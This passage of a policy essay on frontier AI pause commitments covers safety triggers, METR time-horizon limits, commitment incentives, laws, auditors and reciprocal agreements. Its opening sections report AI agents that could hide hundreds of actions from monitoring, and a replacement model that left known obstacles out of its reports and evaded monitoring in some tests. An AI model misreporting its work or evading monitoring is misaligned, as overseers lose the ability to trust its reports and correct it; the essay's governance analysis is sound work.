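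Outside checks were incomplete even three weeks later. In The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), Reuters reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had found several weaknesses during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the groups that it had fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards in use, but neither group had verified this.

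OpenAI has since made its internal procedure more formal. In September it said that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on the most advanced models. The company is still working towards full safety cases, the detailed arguments that industries such as aviation rely on, according to *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. By November it required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to release, according to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It had also decided to train its most advanced models without live internet access.

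Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra delayed the next version by nearly two months, during what Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) calls a "heated battle" with Anthropic. That is evidence that OpenAI would accept a competitive disadvantage for safety. It is harder to tell whether the replacement solved the problem. One stated reason for holding back GPT-6.1 was how it reported its work to users. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that the replacement was more likely than the original GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of its reports. The replacement was also better at evading monitoring in some tests. Without a pass mark fixed in advance, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI changed its standard to let the model pass.

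PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* reports that OpenAI limited its most capable hacking model to approved security teams, saying a general release was too risky, then began selling comparable abilities to the public two weeks later. Better safeguards might have justified the change, but two weeks is little time for outsiders to test them.

### A measure that stops working when it matters

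METR's time horizon is an obvious candidate for a trigger. It is the length of task that an AI system completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In May 2026, METR stated in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its current tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had already reached at least 16 hours.

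If a system completes nearly every task in a test, we learn only that its limit is beyond what the test can measure. A regulator could not then distinguish a system with a horizon of 20 hours from one with a horizon of 200. In the earlier example, a trigger at 16 hours would be at the edge of what METR can measure, and one at 40 hours might never go off.

Longer tests are possible, but they take a lot of work to build. If METR wanted 50 new 40-hour tasks and had three people attempt each one, measuring how long humans take would require 6,000 hours of skilled work. If horizons double every four months, a test that raises the limit from 16 hours to 64 will last only eight months before it is also too short.

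One solution is to treat the trigger as reached whenever the measure fails. A company would then have to stop or add safeguards unless a reliable test showed that its system was below the limit. The company might object that it was being punished for a shortage of tests rather than for anything dangerous. But it would have a strong reason to pay for better tests, whereas a trigger that lapses when the measure fails gives it a reason not to.

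OpenAI proposed another approach around the start of December. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the company wants shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, with each developer showing that it has adequate safeguards before passing a set level. The levels would be based largely on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, alongside other tests. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity scores are hard to compare between companies and miss the gains a model makes by reasoning in steps. Outsiders also can't check OpenAI's published scores because they come from the company's internal code. The proposal specifies roughly when developers should act, but it doesn't yet specify who would measure the levels or who could enforce the limits.

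### Why promises to stop are hard to keep

A company can sincerely promise to stop a project and later find it more profitable to continue. Suppose a project will cost 60 and earn 100, so the company gains 40 by starting it. A penalty of more than 40 would deter it from starting. Now suppose it has already spent 50 when the agreed condition for stopping is met. Finishing would cost 10 more and still earn 100, so the penalty for continuing has to be more than 90 to make it stop. If outsiders have only a 50% chance of noticing the breach, the penalty has to be more than 180.

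Finishing looks so attractive because the company is correctly ignoring the money it has already lost. Rivals can make it more attractive still. If stopping would also mean losing existing customers worth 50 to them, finishing is worth 140 and the penalty has to be over 280.

The guidelines on recombinant DNA came under similar pressure once a valuable discovery was close. In 1977, scientists in San Francisco racing to copy the insulin gene used a piece of bacterial DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. They later said they had destroyed the results and repeated the work with approved material. Berg observed in 2008 that an agreement like Asilomar's would be harder to reach in fields where many scientists work for companies.

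Mengesha adds that companies prefer vague commitments because clear triggers expose their trade-offs and leave them less room to bargain with regulators and competitors. The cautious company also bears the burden of its caution, while most of the benefits go to other people. OpenAI has complained that it had to make such choices without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. Even so, Anthropic delayed the start of training for its new advanced models by six weeks, and said that no safety incident had prompted the decision. But a company can end a voluntary delay whenever it likes.

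### What could bind a developer

A law can impose a penalty large enough to matter and apply it to every developer in a country, so that none gains by being careless. Lawmakers can put the duty to stop in the law and let an agency adjust the threshold as evidence arrives, much as the NIH revised its guidelines. This would reduce the problem critics usually raise, that lawmakers move too slowly and write today's mistakes into rules that are hard to change. The agency would need expert staff whom companies can't easily influence. A national law also leaves foreign rivals free to continue. Anthropic's chief executive proposed legislation on the pace of AI development a few hours before OpenAI published its own plan. OpenAI's plan left open how anyone would enforce its limits and what part governments would play.

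Outside auditors, rather than the developer, could decide whether a trigger for pausing has occurred and whether the developer has met the conditions for restarting. The voluntary arrangements with evaluators and the White House accord do not give outsiders that power. Auditors with a veto could be too cautious, since people would blame them for a disaster but rarely for a cure that arrived late. Setting the restart conditions in advance would limit the discretion of both the developer and the auditors.

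Mengesha proposes a public register in which developers, cloud providers and government agencies would file plans for what they would do if a given event happened. Each could post a bond, which it would lose if it failed to act. But the calculation above suggests that a leading AI company's bond would have to be enormous, and somebody would still have to prove that the company had failed to act. The register might help more by showing when two organisations were each relying on the other to act.

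Reciprocal agreements address the fear of losing to a rival, because each developer or country promises to stop only if the others do. Mengesha cites experiments in which people must together contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. When they don't know how much is enough, contributions collapse, even if everyone wants to cooperate, because each person doubts that the others will contribute. A clear threshold might therefore help even if it is somewhat arbitrary, because everyone would know when to expect the others to act.

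The main objection is that cheating may be hard to detect. Inspectors could count missiles under nuclear treaties, but a forbidden training run may look much like any other work in a data centre. Companies that agree among themselves to slow down may also break competition law, so they would probably need a government's permission. The economic models discussed earlier support speed limits that regulators adjust as they learn. Developers or governments could agree on such a limit more easily than on a complete halt, because each would lose less if another cheated. A limit on the size of training runs would also be easier to check than a promise about how a company will use them.
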